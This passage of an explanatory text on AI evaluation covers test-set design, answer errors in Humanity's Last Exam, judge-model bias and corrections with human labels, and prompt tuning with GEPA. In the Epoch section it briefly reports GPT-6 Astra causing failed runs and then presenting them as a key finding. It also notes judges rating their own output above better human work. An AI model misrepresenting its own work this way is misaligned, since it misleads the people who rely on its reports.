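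A person can still easily judge a reply about a refund. If the shop trains its chatbot on refund questions, someone should read a sample of the passing replies each week during training and add a test for each new way that bad replies pass. A reader would immediately notice a reply that gives three refund amounts, but the original program would pass it every time.

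## Building evaluation questions and reference answers

The person who reads the furniture chatbot's replies each week can add tests only for problems that have already turned up. The shop also needs questions about situations it hasn't met yet, such as a product recall. Building such a set takes six steps, and people and models can share the work in all of them:

| Step | What people supply | What a model or program can do |
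|---|---|---|
| Decide what to measure | The purpose of the test | Suggest things to measure |
| Choose groups and situations | A view of which customers and mishaps matter | Search for groups the chatbot serves badly |
| Write the items | Real cases and odd ones they remember | Draft variations |
| Write reference answers or a rubric | Rulings on cases the policy leaves open | Work out answers that follow from a rule |
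| Verify | Decisions on disputed items | Flag suspicious items |
| Retire | News that the policy or the world has changed | Track which items every version now passes |

### Choosing what to measure

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to measure how well models do professional work. The test covers 44 occupations with high total wages and mostly digital work, chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP.

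In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP. They want to track the strongest models, so they choose the fields where they expect those models to matter most. They leave out government and real estate and include chip design and quantitative trading.

The two teams disagree about what a test is for. The first list would be more useful to an official planning for changes in employment, and the second to an investor in AI companies. A model could draw up either list, but only after someone told it which one they wanted.

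The choice of tasks has a large effect on the score. In the original GDPval study, professionals judged 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested, to be at least as good as a human expert's. In the Remote Labor Index, people also compare each piece of AI work with a paid professional's. The much newer Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on only 15.8% of the index's projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

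### Finding the groups a system serves badly

An average score can hide a group for which the system works poorly. Suppose the shop's chatbot handles 276 of its 300 test messages correctly, or 92%, but only 12 of the 20 about mattresses, or 60%. Data slicing, which scores each group separately, would reveal the weakness.

When nobody suspects a particular group, a program can search for groups on which the model does badly. Zha and colleagues describe one such program, SliceFinder, which looks for groups that a person can describe in a few features.

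Such a search will also find groups that score badly just by chance. If the chatbot's mistakes fell at random, about 18 of every 1,000 groups of 20 messages would still score 75% or lower. The shop should collect new messages from a suspicious group and test the chatbot on them before trying to fix anything.

Then somebody has to decide which groups matter. The search might find messages sent after ten at night, messages with spelling mistakes and messages about cots. Four bad replies about cots could be more urgent than 40 bad replies to late-night messages, because a cot that comes apart can injure a baby. The search also can't find a group that is missing from the data. If none of the 300 messages came from a blind customer, the shop won't learn how well the chatbot describes an assembly diagram.

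Another kind of test, which researchers call *algorithmic recourse*, looks for the smallest change that would reverse a decision. If the chatbot refuses a refund, a program can search for the most similar request it would have approved. If the only difference is that the customer bought the table two days later, the 30-day rule probably explains the refusal. If the only difference is the customer's name, the shop has found a bias.

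### Testing for conditions that have changed

Slicing finds weaknesses in the kind of data the shop already has, while a distribution-shift set tests the chatbot on different kinds of messages it may get next year.

Sometimes the shop can simulate the shift with old data. Suppose the chatbot is right on 96% of delivery messages and 80% of damage messages. If nine messages in ten are about delivery and the rest are about damage, it is right 94.4% of the time. If a badly packed shipment arrives and half of the messages are about damage, its accuracy falls to 88%. The shop can calculate this without new labels, provided the new damage messages resemble the old ones.

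If the shop starts selling in another country, though, reweighting won't help, because nothing in the old data shows how customers there write or what the law there entitles them to. A program could generate imitation messages, but Zha and colleagues note that no single measure captures the quality and variety of generated test data, so someone who knows the new customers has to read a sample and judge whether it is realistic. Otherwise the shop may spend weeks preparing the chatbot for complaints that these customers wouldn't send.

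### Tasks from working professionals

Experienced professionals wrote GDPval's 1,320 tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues required them to have at least four years of experience in their occupation, and the average was 14. Candidates also had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Each expert wrote a request based on real work, attached any files it needed and supplied the finished product. Models screened the tasks, and other experts reviewed each one at least three times, and five times on average, with revisions between reviews.

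Experts in the relevant occupation graded 220 of the tasks by comparing and ranking unlabelled pieces of work. OpenAI collected nine comparisons per task for each model, or nearly 2,000 in total per model, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. The experts may sometimes have guessed which work came from a model. For example, Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI also trained a model to grade, and it agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues don't regard the model as a full substitute for the experts, and it can't grade every task.

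A count of wins also doesn't show how bad the losses are. Other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost and rated about 29% of its work bad or worse, including roughly 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of the ratings, they judged GPT-5's work better than the human version. They rated the rest usable but weaker.

The tasks are also tidier than real work because each request explains what the client wants and where to find the information. When the researchers cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. A professional might have called the client, but GDPval doesn't allow that. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model carries out an intent that somebody has already spelled out.

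### Physicians' criteria instead of a model answer

When a question has many good answers, a test can score replies with a rubric. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, does this for 5,000 conversations about health. A group of 262 physicians wrote criteria for judging the next reply in each conversation. A model checks which criteria the reply meets, and each one it meets adds or subtracts up to ten points. On criteria that several physicians had also applied, OpenAI found that the model agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

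The points show how much each criterion matters, which a list of criteria alone would not. The furniture shop's rubric gives two points for stating the refund deadline and five for making no delivery promise. A reply that states the deadline but promises a date gets 2 points out of 7. If the rubric also deducted five points for a promise, the same reply would get −3, and a chatbot could no longer make up for false promises by being helpful about refunds. The shop's owner should decide how many points to deduct.

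### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Questions written by experts can still have wrong answers. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, organised by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that nearly 1,000 contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes. A question went to human reviewers only if several leading models failed it. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 passed this step. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped refine the questions, and organisers and experts approved the final set.

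In July 2025 the research company FutureHouse published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using an AI research agent and independent experts. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*, reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The exam's organisers later checked a health-focused subset and put its error rate at 18%.

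One reason is that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

The rule that models must fail also favoured questions with wrong official answers. A model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong, so the question nearly always passes the filter. If only 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer and all 2,100 got through, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers. Any project that keeps only the items models get wrong has this problem and needs unusually careful checking.

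### Correcting the exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and its answer, several models made eight attempts at the question, and a second group of experts weighed the evidence. When a question looked repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections, and the second group chose between them or combined them.

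The reviewers kept 668 of the exam's questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 marked as uncertain. Some revisions only corrected the explanation, which doesn't affect scores, and many uncertain questions needed knowledge that the reviewers lacked, so these figures don't mean that three quarters of the exam was wrong.

One faulty question concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model predicts the next words and a larger one accepts or rejects them. The question was what the acceptance rate should be if the same model fills both roles. The official answer was "less than 1", because chips introduce tiny numerical differences. The reviewers changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. An engineer might defend the original answer, so the question should have specified whether it was about theory or hardware.

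The corrections raised every model's score. The last two columns cover only questions where the reviewers changed the question or the answer:

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
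| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

For most models, the gain on the whole exam is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions. That suggests the reviewers changed the question or answer in roughly a quarter of the text-only items they tested the models on.

After correction, the models did better on the changed questions than on the exam as a whole. This may be because wrong official answers had let easier questions through the filter. It could also be because the reviewers used models' answers as evidence when they looked for errors, which may have biased some corrections towards answers that models tend to give. The table doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

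### How wrong answers limit a score

Let $e$ be the share of items with a wrong reference answer, $a$ the share of the sound items that a model gets right, and $m$ the chance that it happens to give the wrong reference answer on the others. Its score is

$$s = (1-e)\,a + e\,m$$

A model that is always right never matches a wrong reference answer, so $m$ is 0 and its score is $1-e$. If 18% of the reference answers are wrong, it scores 82%, and if 29% are wrong, it scores 71%. A model that scores higher must have matched some of the wrong answers, perhaps because they were in its training data or because it repeats a misconception held by the question's author.

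Errors in the reference answers also make models' scores more alike. Suppose two models score ten points apart on questions with correct reference answers, and neither model's answers match the incorrect ones. If 29% of the reference answers are wrong, the measured gap shrinks to about seven points.

Even a low error rate in the reference labels becomes a problem as systems improve. Suppose 3% of the furniture shop's labels are wrong. A chatbot that answers 80% of the correctly labelled items right will fail 22.4% of the test, with about one failure in eight caused by a wrong label. If the chatbot improves to 98%, it will fail only 4.9%, but wrong labels will cause about three in five of those failures. Training the chatbot to remove the failures caused by wrong labels will make it worse.

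### Checking answers without redoing them all

Models can help people decide which reference answers to check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, tested several models on 73 multiple-choice questions from statistics exams. If at most one model chose the reference answer, a person compared the question with the original exam papers. The researchers found and corrected two wrong reference answers this way. Most of the other flagged questions were just hard or depended on a picture. Models' confidence can also help people choose what to check, since Zhai and colleagues found that reference answers are more often wrong where a model is confident but marked wrong.

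Both methods miss mistakes that the models share with an item's author, so a team should also check a random sample.

The value of an audit depends as much on what people check as on how many items they read. Six people audited 150 of the 959 items in *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how misleading text affects models, and passed 149. They assumed that the underlying facts were correct and checked only whether the researchers had built each item as intended. The result is good evidence that the items were built carefully, but the audit didn't test whether the answers are true.

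It is worth reading outside reviews of a published test before relying on it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the research group Epoch AI had recently reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

### Questions written by models

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used language models to write 154 sets of test questions about models' own behaviour, such as whether they repeat a user's opinions back. Crowd workers agreed with 90–100% of the labels. Anthropic's later tools, Petri and Bloom, automate more of the job. A researcher describes a situation or a behaviour, and models then simulate the conversations and score them. The researcher still has to choose which behaviour to look for.

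The amount of checking that model-generated questions need depends on what the model has to invent. *VeRA* (2026) describes a system that turns existing maths problems into new ones. Experts audited 220 fresh versions of competition problems, where a program computes the new answer, and found no errors. They also audited 2,299 versions that were meant to be harder. Only 1,733 passed at first, so about a quarter would have gone into the test with a fault without the audit. Another 454 passed after repairs.

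An audit that finds no errors still leaves room for some. If $n$ independent items are all correct, the highest error rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% level, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For the 209 fresh versions that the system had actually generated, this gives 1.4%. But several versions can come from the same answer program and share its mistakes, so we can instead count each of the 149 programs once, which gives 2.0%. Similarly, if the shop checks 100 questions written from only ten templates and finds no errors, it has learned little more than that the ten templates work.

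### Grading models by an employer's own standard

Tests with fixed answers leave out a lot of what an employer wants. Epoch AI therefore proposed repeatedly testing models on tasks that people do regularly at work. It began with its own staff's jobs.

In an October 2026 round of tests, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model got its own workspace, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt without help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee.

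Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work in the evaluation, partly because the missing 35% included the hardest part. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Its report might have earned most of the points on a checklist that covered completeness and clear findings, but a researcher would discard the result.

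In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models, whose work staff graded by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. No model met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt.

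The 17-point gap is a rough figure, because with 11 tasks, as in October, one task's result can move the average by up to nine points. The staff also graded by their own organisation's taste, and another employer might rank the models differently. But that standard makes the result useful to Epoch, which wants to know whether it could publish the work. Grading by the models couldn't have answered that question, because they rated their own output above better work by people.

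### Retiring questions

An evaluation item stops being useful when every serious system passes it. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Hong and colleagues say Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

HLE's organisers keep a private set of questions in case models have seen the answers to the public ones. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably learned some of the answers.

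Another solution is to keep replacing the questions. *JFinBench* (2026) uses a program to extract questions from the latest Japanese certification exams in finance. People review the results because early versions contained mistakes obvious to a reader. The program had treated numbered conditions in a question as the possible answers and copied "continued on the next page" into the text.

Other items become wrong suddenly, as some of the furniture shop's did when the refund rule changed in January. Until someone updated the reference answers, a chatbot with the new rule in its prompt would have failed the questions about the deadline, and the old version would have scored higher.

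## Scoring answers with a judge model and a sample of human labels

Once the furniture shop has updated its reference answers, it can measure what share of a new chatbot's replies are acceptable. Suppose the chatbot has answered 10,000 old customer messages. A judge model can score every reply against the shop's rubric, but the shop can afford careful human labels for only about 200. The shop will use the average score to decide whether to release the chatbot. The AltRA-Test shows whether a judge could replace an annotator, but not how far the judge's average score is from the one people would give.

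### High agreement, wrong score

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, showed that a judge can agree with people on most items and still get the average score badly wrong. Suppose 70% of the replies are acceptable and the judge agrees with people on 85% of them. The judge's score will be 85% if all its mistakes are accepting bad replies, and 55% if they are all rejecting good ones. Either way the score is 15 points off, and scoring another 10,000 replies won't reduce that error.

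A judge with the same bias for every chatbot would still rank them correctly, but the bias can depend on which chatbot it is scoring, and a judge that is weaker than the chatbots can even reverse their order. Suppose the judge's own answers to 100 yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key, and 80 of them are right. Both chatbots get those 80 questions right. Chatbot A also gets five of the other 20 right and chatbot B gets 15, so their true scores are 85 and 95. On those 20 questions, the key marks correct answers as wrong and wrong answers as correct, so A scores 95 and B scores 85.

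Real models fit this pattern only loosely. Dorner and colleagues used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was right 79% of the time, to grade ten leading models of 2024 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. The resulting ranking was badly scrambled but not reversed. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, but made its mistakes at random, ranked the models almost perfectly.

### Judges that are consistent but biased

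*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models on three public benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where experts chose the better of two chat replies, the judges matched the experts 79–85% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.38 to 0.51.

Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which they assume happens a third of the time. At that rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, so chance can't explain the whole gap. The rest probably comes from ties, because the agreement figure leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. Anyone who quotes an agreement rate should therefore explain how they counted ties.

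A judge that gives the same verdict every time can still be wrong. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for consistency across repeated runs, where 1 is perfect. The researchers showed it every pair of replies in both orders, so a judge with no preference for a position would have chosen the first reply half the time. Qwen chose it at a rate 19 percentage points away from half. Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost as consistent, and its rate was 12.5 points away.

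A judge that did well on one benchmark didn't always do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so some judges may do better in normal use.

### Instructions that erase real differences

The obvious remedy is to tell the judge to ignore whatever misleads it. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tried this with citations. They took pairs of answers with the same content and added source labels and blocks of evidence to one answer in each pair. GPT-5.5 preferred the answer with the additions 85.8% of the time. Strict instructions to ignore citations removed this preference.

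The same instructions also made the judge miss differences that mattered. In another 100 pairs, both answers reached the right conclusion, but the plain one gave complete reasoning and the decorated one left out a step. Two annotators both preferred the plain answer in 91 of these pairs. With ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always chose the plain answer. It did so 71.5% of the time when the instructions put correctness first, and only 11% of the time under the strictest instructions. Nearly all its other verdicts were ties.

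The strictest version was a stress test that nobody would recommend, but a team might well tell a judge to put correctness first. Checking the judges on easy cases wouldn't have exposed the problem, because they still got at least 93% of the obvious right-or-wrong choices correct.

Zhao and colleagues recovered almost all the lost distinctions by splitting the work into two calls. In the first, a model summarises each answer's content and reasoning without its citations. In the second, the judge compares the summaries. This costs five to six times as much. The summaries also record any missing support, so the first call may already do part of the judging.

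### Biases that comparisons cannot reveal

Another idea is to estimate the bias from the judge's own comparisons and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved that comparisons alone don't contain the necessary information. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a biased judge acts as if reply $i$ had the score

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + c\,x_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is its quality, $x_i$ is 1 for an elaborate reply and 0 for a terse one, and $c$ is the bonus for elaboration. Suppose elaborate replies score 2 points higher than terse ones. They may be 2 points better, or equally good with a bonus of 2. Both explanations predict the same result for every comparison, so more comparisons can't separate them. In an experiment, 26 times as many comparisons added no information about $c$.

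Software for removing length bias still produces an answer, because it assumes that quality is unrelated to length. That assumption can make the judge less accurate. On a set of news summaries where people tended to prefer longer ones, the correction reduced the share of the best summaries that the judge found from 52% to 43%.

One solution is to collect a few trusted labels and use the corrected scores only if they match these labels at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. But even with 40, it applied a useful correction only 59% of the time.

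The other solution needs no human labels. A team writes the same content in a terse style and an elaborate one, then has the judge compare the two. If the extra words add nothing of value, any consistent preference for one version must be bias. This method measures only the biases that the team thought to test.

The correction helped cheap judges most. With it, the share of the best answers they found rose by 20 to 32 percentage points for five of them, while most of the strongest judges had found them all without it. One of the five, GPT-4o mini, chose the elaborate version every time when the content was equal. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict for the same model. The two results are compatible, because Xu and colleagues also found that judges penalised obvious padding. The bias seems to be towards text that sounds substantial, which word count may not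 capture.

### Subtracting the judge's average error

The shop doesn't need to know why its judge is biased if it can measure the average error. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced under that name in 2023, averages the judge's scores on many replies and then corrects the result using the few that people have labelled:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} j_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\,(h_k - j_k)$$

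Here $j$ is the judge's score and $h$ is the human one, with 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. The first sum covers the $N$ replies that only the judge scored, and the second covers the $n$ replies that also have a human label.

Suppose 70% of the chatbot's replies are acceptable, and the judge is right on 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. A typical sample of 200 looks like this:

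| | People accept | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 126 | 24 | 150 |
| Judge rejects | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The judge agrees with people on 162 replies, or 81%. It accepts 75% of the sample and people accept 70%, so its bias is +5 points. If the judge also accepts 75% of the other 10,000 replies, subtracting the bias gives a corrected score of 70%.

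Without the correction, the shop would report 75% with a margin of error of 0.8 points, a narrow range that excludes the true score. The 200 human labels alone would give 70% with a margin of 6.4 points.

The correction removes the bias, but it adds noise because it rests on only 200 replies. Giving the judge's scores a weight, $\lambda$, reduces that noise:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar h_n + \lambda\,(\bar j_N - \bar j_n)$$

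This formula starts from the average human label, $\bar h_n$. If the judge's average is higher on the labelled sample than on the other replies, the sample was probably a little easier than usual, so the formula lowers the estimate. A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 gives the average human label alone.

With the best weight and plentiful judge scores, each human label does the work of

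$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

labels, where $r$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. For the shop,

$$r = \frac{0.63 - 0.70\times0.75}{\sqrt{0.70\times0.30\times0.75\times0.25}} \approx 0.53$$

where 0.63 is the share of replies that both accept. So $r^2$ is 0.28 and $\tau$ is about 1.39, which means that 200 human labels do the work of about 278. The best weight here is 0.56, and the margin of error shrinks to ±5.4 points. The unweighted correction would have made them worth only 224.

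In practice, the shop has to estimate the best weight from its labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *No Free Lunch* that estimating it from few labels can make the result worse than ignoring the judge. For normally distributed scores, the judge helps only if its correlation with the human labels, $r$, is at least $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of human labels. If the correlation is 0.1, the shop would need at least 102 human labels for the judge to help.

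### Why a judge rarely saves more than half the labels

Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can beat the weighted formula if it has only a random sample scored by both people and the judge, plus further scores from the judge. They also proved that when the judge's agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own score, $r^2$ is at most 0.5. In that case $\tau$ is at most 2, so no unbiased correction can cut the human labels needed by more than half, however many replies the judge scores.

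The proof starts with three unknown numbers: the share of replies that are good, the share of good replies that the judge accepts, and the share of bad replies that it accepts. Judge scores alone give only the judge's overall acceptance rate. A rate of 75% fits the shop's case, but it also fits a perfect judge and a chatbot that is right 75% of the time. Distinguishing the two cases requires human labels. The Cramér-Rao bound, the standard limit on how precise an unbiased estimate can be, then exactly matches the precision of the weighted formula.

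Among judges that make at least as many mistakes as the chatbot, the most informative one catches every bad reply but also rejects some good ones. If ten of 100 replies are bad, it rejects those ten and ten good ones, which gives an $r^2$ of 0.44 and a $\tau$ of 1.8. As the chatbot approaches perfection, $\tau$ approaches 2 but never reaches it.

The condition compares a judge's accuracy with a chatbot's, which makes most sense when judging an answer is about as hard as writing one. The shop's judge doesn't meet the condition, because it errs on 19% of replies while the chatbot fails on 30%. For a judge that makes at least $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the chatbot, the limit is $2/\varepsilon$, or about 3.2 here. The actual figure is 1.39, so a judge can fall well below the limit.

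Dorner and colleagues' measurements were also mostly well below the limit. On MMLU, $\tau$ exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, $\tau$ came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no raised $\tau$, but it stayed below 2 for the strongest models. All these models are now old. Better judges will save more labels only if they improve faster than the models they evaluate.

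### Methods that escape the limit

A method can get past the limit only with information that the theorem leaves out. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) contrasts prediction-powered inference with methods that model the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction of this second type. If the judge accepts 90% of good replies and 40% of bad ones, and 75% of all replies, the share of good replies must be

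$$\frac{0.75-0.40}{0.90-0.40} = 0.70$$

The limit still applies if the shop has to estimate the 90% and 40% from the same 200 human labels, but it disappears if the shop knows them exactly. In that case, according to Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, each human label is worth $1 + (N/n)\,r^2$ labels. With 10,000 judge scores, the shop's 200 labels would be worth 3,000.

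Nobody knows these rates exactly, and a wrong value causes a bias that more judge scores can't remove. If the shop assumed that its judge accepts 35% of bad replies when the true rate is 40%, it would report a score of nearly 73%. Rates measured on an earlier chatbot could easily be off by that much.

Shen and colleagues therefore assume only that each rate lies within a range, which they estimate from the human labels. They accept a little bias in return for less random variation, so a theorem about unbiased methods does not apply to their method. Average squared error fell modestly, by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they also grouped the items by the judge's confidence. The method helped most when human labels were scarce.

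| Approach | Extra assumption | Effect on the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted correction | None | The limit applies |
| Fixed error rates | The rates are right for this chatbot | No limit, but wrong rates cause a lasting bias |
| Ranges for the error rates | The true rates lie within the ranges | The theorem doesn't apply, but measured gains are modest |
| A judge that errs less often than the chatbot | Judging is easier than answering, or the judge is stronger | The limit rises to $2/\varepsilon$ |
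| Separate corrections by topic | The judge beats the chatbot on some topics | The limit still applies on the other topics |
| The same content in two styles | Style doesn't affect quality | The theorem doesn't apply, but this removes only one bias |

Adding judges doesn't avoid the limit, because the theorem treats a panel's combined verdict as the verdict of one judge. A panel may be more accurate than its individual judges, but the judges often make the same mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites the study *Nine judges, two effective votes*. If the errors of every pair of judges had a correlation of 0.44, nine judges would cancel about as much error as two independent ones, and 32 would cancel only slightly more.

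Panels also use up human labels, because the shop needs labels to choose the judges, learn how to combine their verdicts and check the result. Seven judges that each accept or reject a reply can produce 128 patterns of votes, so 200 labels would provide fewer than two examples per pattern on average. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) tested simple ways of combining seven judges against a table that has a separate entry for each pattern. The simple methods had lower error in 16 of 20 tests, though the difference was statistically clear in only 11.

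### Choosing how many replies people should label

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives practical rules for combining judge scores with human labels. With those rules, the shop could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose a margin of error.** For a score near 70% and a margin of ±5 points, human labels alone would require $1.96^2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 / 0.05^2$, or about 323 replies.
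2. **Finish the judge's prompt on other replies.** As with the AltRA-Test, tuning it on the labelled sample would flatter the judge, and the correction would then be wrong.
3. **Pick the replies at random and hide the judge's scores from the annotators.** If people label only the replies that look suspicious, the simple formula will no longer give the right correction.
4. **Label about 60 replies and calculate $r^2$.** The shop needs at least 30 human labels for each chatbot it tests. If $r^2$ is below 0.2, it should drop the judge and rely on people.
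5. **Multiply the number from step 1 by $1 - r^2$.** *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb and warns that its formulas become less accurate with fewer than 20 labels. An $r^2$ of 0.28 reduces 323 replies to about 233, including the 60 already labelled.
6. **Label the remaining replies and report the corrected score.** The report should include the margin of error and how well the judge matched people.

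The result of step 4 is rough because, with 60 labels, an estimated $r^2$ of 0.28 could have a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. The shop should therefore plan for about 290 labels and recalculate as they come in.

Saving 90 labels may not justify the work of building a judge for a single test, but it could if the shop tests a new version every week. Each version still needs its own human labels, because the judge's bias may have changed.

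Small improvements take many more human labels to measure. To estimate the difference between two versions to within three points, the shop would need about 1,800 labels for each version, or 1,300 with this judge. Testing both versions on the same messages would usually reduce these numbers.

The calculation also treats every unacceptable reply alike. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), which gives a method for choosing how many human labels to use, says that expert ratings remain the standard in areas such as safety and mental health. So an engineer should still check every reply that mentions a load limit, whatever the judge's score.

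## Writing and tuning prompts

If the corrected score shows that the furniture chatbot still promises delivery dates, the quickest fix is to change its prompt. Collecting more preferences and retraining the model could take weeks, while adding "never promise a delivery date" takes a minute and applies from the next conversation.

A prompt is inference data, meaning input the model receives when it is used. The model gives reply $y$ with probability $q(y \mid p, x)$, where $p$ is the prompt and $x$ is the customer's message. Editing the prompt changes $p$ but leaves the model $q$ fixed, whereas training changes $q$.

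Some prompts are written for a single task. For example, an employee might give a model labelling instructions for sorting 500 old messages by product, then look through the results before using them. A mistake in that prompt affects only one batch. *Standing instructions*, also called a system prompt, are the text that a deployed system adds to every conversation. Customers usually don't see them, staff don't read most of the replies, and a mistake affects every customer until someone notices it.

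### How a program searches for a better prompt

People can write and revise prompts by hand, but a program can try many more versions. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method that researchers have since applied to many tasks. The developer supplies a first prompt, a way to score outputs and two sets of labelled examples. The program learns from the training examples and uses the validation examples to choose between prompts. It then works as follows:

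1. Score the first prompt on every validation example and put it in a pool.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on three training examples.
3. Give a language model the prompt, the outputs, their scores and any written feedback, such as which requirement an output failed. The model writes a new version of the prompt.
4. Run the new version on the same three examples and discard it if the score hasn't improved.
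5. Otherwise, score it on every validation example and add it to the pool.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average on the validation examples.

In step 2, GEPA sometimes picks a prompt that doesn't have the best average score. Suppose one prompt handles 80% of the shop's messages well and another handles only 70%, but the second is the only prompt that gets two awkward damage complaints right. GEPA may revise the second prompt to build on what it does well. On four tasks with a small model, Qwen3 8B, this approach raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when GEPA always revised the current best prompt.

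### A privacy task with 222 labelled examples

In one of the tasks, PUPA, a trusted model gets help from a more powerful outside model. It has to rewrite the user's question so that the outside model can answer it without learning the user's private details. The score combines the quality of the final answer with how much private information leaked. GEPA used 111 training and 111 validation examples. On 221 other examples, GPT-4.1 Mini's score rose from 78.6 to 94.5 out of 100.

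The gains on other tasks varied widely:

| Task for GPT-4.1 Mini | Training examples | Validation examples | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting private details (PUPA) | 111 | 111 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Answering questions from several documents (HotpotQA) | 150 | 300 | 38.0 | 69.0 |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 45 | 45 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| Following exact instructions (IFBench) | 150 | 300 | 47.8 | 52.7 |

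Running GEPA on all six tasks in the study cost $86, not counting the labels. GPT-4.1 Mini is an old model, but tuning can still help newer ones. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on a set of maths problems from 85.2% to 90.8%.

Tuning doesn't always work, though. On a varied set of reasoning tasks in *p1* (2026), GEPA barely changed the model's performance. Tuning also doesn't make a small model perform as well as a large one. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of spotting invented citations, Claude Haiku 4.5 with a tuned prompt caught far fewer than Claude Opus 4.7 with the default prompt, at a similar rate of false alarms. A better prompt also rarely changes whether a judge model can replace human annotators.

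### What people still supply

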